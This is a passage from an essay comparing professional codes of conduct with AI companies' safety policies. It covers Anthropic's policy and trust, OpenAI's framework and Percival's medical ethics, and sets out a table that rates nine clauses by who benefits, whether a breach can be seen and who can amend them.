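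A lay seat can also achieve very little, because lay members' powers matter more than their presence. North Carolina's dental board had eight members: six practising dentists, a hygienist and one consumer. In the 2000s dentists complained to the board about shops and salons that whitened teeth, mostly objecting to their lower prices, and the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop. A dentist ran the investigation, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer took part. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it.

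Anthropic's nearest equivalent to lay members is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and the reviewers need its approval. The company's board must consult the trust before changing the policy but does not need its approval.

### Who can change the clause

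Contract lawyers call a promise illusory if the person making it remains free to do as he likes. A company that can rewrite its code at any time comes close to making such a promise, although it may lose some credibility if it rewrites the code. Such a change may also matter outside the company. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union.

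Frequent changes to a code are not necessarily bad. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In April it gave the trust the power to demand reviews. In July, citing the sensitivity of some information and its own growth, it stopped sharing completely unredacted risk reports with all staff who have ordinary clearance, and now promises them to at least 200 employees. The April change allowed more scrutiny and the July change allowed less, so we have to read the amendments and not just count them. A code is also no safer because nobody changes it, and the AMA kept its consultation clause for 56 years.

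### Nine clauses in a table

One clause, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, needs explaining before it can go into a table. It requires the company to decide whether AI is dangerously speeding up AI development. The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the previous pace, and AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

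Suppose that more computing power and better algorithms each used to contribute a factor of 3 a year, for a total of 9. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, for a total of 9 × 9 = 81. Now suppose that progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without AI's help, but stays at 9 with it. AI has doubled the pace, because 3 × 3 = 9, but progress is no faster than before. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that this would not meet the threshold, which is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. A steady trend gives less reason to expect that.

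Seven of the nine clauses in the table come from the current policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the other two come from Percival's chapter on private practice. Readers cannot use the table to rank the companies, because each company also has its own rules on the subjects where the example comes from the other. An asterisk marks a judgement that a fair reader could dispute.

| Clause | Who gains? | Cost to the author | Can outsiders see a breach? | Who judges?* | Who can change it? |
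|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability threshold** (Anthropic): treat AI research as automated once the test above is met | The public, if it triggers precautions in time* | Low before the threshold, higher after it | Partly; Anthropic has the best evidence | Anthropic | Its board, after consulting the trust |
| **Required safeguards** (OpenAI): before releasing a model with "high" capability, sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Possible victims; OpenAI, if it avoids a disaster | High if a release has to wait* | Partly; users can find some weak safeguards | OpenAI's leaders; its board can overrule them | OpenAI's leaders; its board can overrule them |
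| **Delay when ahead** (Anthropic): if clearly first to a highly capable model, wait for a strong safety argument | The public | Up to the whole lead* | Rarely | Anthropic | Its board, after consulting the trust |
| **Internal models** (Anthropic): publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | The public and staff | Some secrecy about new models | No* | Anthropic | Its board, after consulting the trust |
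| **Publication** (OpenAI): for major releases, publish test results and the reasons for release, with redactions if necessary | Users and researchers; OpenAI's reputation* | Low for a careful company | A missing report, yes; a missing fact, no | OpenAI | OpenAI's leaders; its board can overrule them |
| **Outside review** (Anthropic): get a review of any significantly redacted risk report on highly capable models | The public | Staff time and possible criticism | A missing review, yes; a wrong decision that none is due, hardly* | Anthropic's officers or board, or the trust | Its board, after consulting the trust |
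| **Amendment** (OpenAI): review the framework at least once a year | OpenAI, which stays flexible; the public, if the rules keep up* | Low | No, if the review changes nothing | OpenAI | OpenAI's leaders; its board can overrule them |
| **Common fees** (Percival): follow the town's general rule on charges | Doctors; perhaps poorer patients* | Patients won by undercutting | Yes, patients know what they paid | Other doctors | The town's doctors |
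| **Retirement** (Percival): stop practising once your faculties fail | Patients | The doctor's income | Not until the decline shows | The doctor | Percival, or a society that adopts his rule |

We can check the method against Percival's two articles, because the earlier evidence about them is fairly clear. The retirement article serves patients but is almost impossible to enforce. The fee article mainly helps doctors, yet patients know the price and colleagues can easily punish a man who undercuts them. If we gave each clause a point for every good answer, the fee article might well score higher.

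So we should not add up the answers. Asking who gains and who loses helps to show whose interests a clause serves, while the other questions help us judge whether anyone can rely on it. The retirement article needs an examiner, and British doctors eventually got one. An examiner for the fee article would only have strengthened the cartel. Before we demand better enforcement of a clause in an AI company's code, we should likewise check that we want people to obey it.

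### Where a fair reader could disagree

The asterisk over the column on judges applies to all seven AI clauses. California can penalise a large developer that breaks its published framework, so the companies may not be the only judges. But both companies cover their legal duties in separate documents. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and addresses requirements such as California's elsewhere, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies only what OpenAI calls relevant parts of its approach. Comparing each clause with the company's legal document would show which promises the state can probably enforce, though a court might still have to decide unclear cases.

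The dispute over the capability threshold is about the July clarification. It could have served Anthropic by postponing the company's duties, or the public by tying the threshold to the worst danger. Someone with access to the evidence could settle this by applying the wording from before and after July to the same models. If the results are always the same, the change did no harm.

Outsiders cannot do this well. METR reported in November that much of the evidence it saw but could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about it too. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. She read the public part and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

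Four days later Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold, but on different grounds. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about the company's research.

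The two statements matter for the clause on outside review. A review is compulsory only if a significantly redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The company could therefore say that it has met the threshold but that no model in its next report has. The policy's summary of plans for this threshold includes outside review without mentioning redactions, but a footnote says that the summary adds no separate promises. METR is already reviewing Anthropic's reports, so the public may lose nothing for now. The next report, due by mid-February 2027, will show how Anthropic reads the clause if it states whether the review was compulsory.

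How much OpenAI's safeguards clause restricts the company depends on how strictly its leaders interpret the word "sufficiently". The clause could delay a product for months, or have almost no effect if they interpret it loosely. A list of releases that OpenAI had postponed, with the missing safeguard in each case, would be good evidence that the clause restricts the company, especially if an outside evaluator confirmed the dates.

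Anthropic's promise to wait when it is ahead may require little waiting, because the company can resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If its lead is four months and the safety work takes six, it may resume when a rival catches up after four months, with the safety work unfinished. Waiting would still be a sacrifice, because a four-month lead is worth a great deal of money. But the clause applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, and it may never have such evidence in a close race. The company's internal estimates of its rivals' progress, with their dates, would show whether the clause has ever come close to applying.

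The "no" for internal models may soon be out of date. The 30 days begin when Anthropic decides that a model poses significantly greater risks, and the public cannot see whether or when it has done so. METR's staff inside the company might be able to. We would need to know whether Anthropic has to tell them about each decision and whether they may publish its date. The policy also provides for an outside check, roughly once a year, on whether the company followed its main procedures, but Anthropic does not promise in the policy to publish the result.

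Whether OpenAI's published test results mainly serve the public or its reputation depends on what people do with them. If a hospital refused to use a model because of a weakness described in the report, or a researcher found an error that OpenAI then corrected, that would be evidence of a public benefit. If the reports never contain anything that could put off a buyer, it is more likely that they mainly serve OpenAI's reputation.

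OpenAI could likewise use the yearly review to keep its rules up to date or to remove rules that get in its way. For each past change, it would help to know whether the old rule would have restricted any model the company was developing at the time. OpenAI has that information and could show it to an evaluator without publishing its product plans.

The evidence on Percival's fee rule would be in doctors' account books, if enough of them survive. His defenders would have a good case if doctors treated more poor patients at lower fees after their town adopted a common fee rule, but not if the doctors only charged rich patients more.
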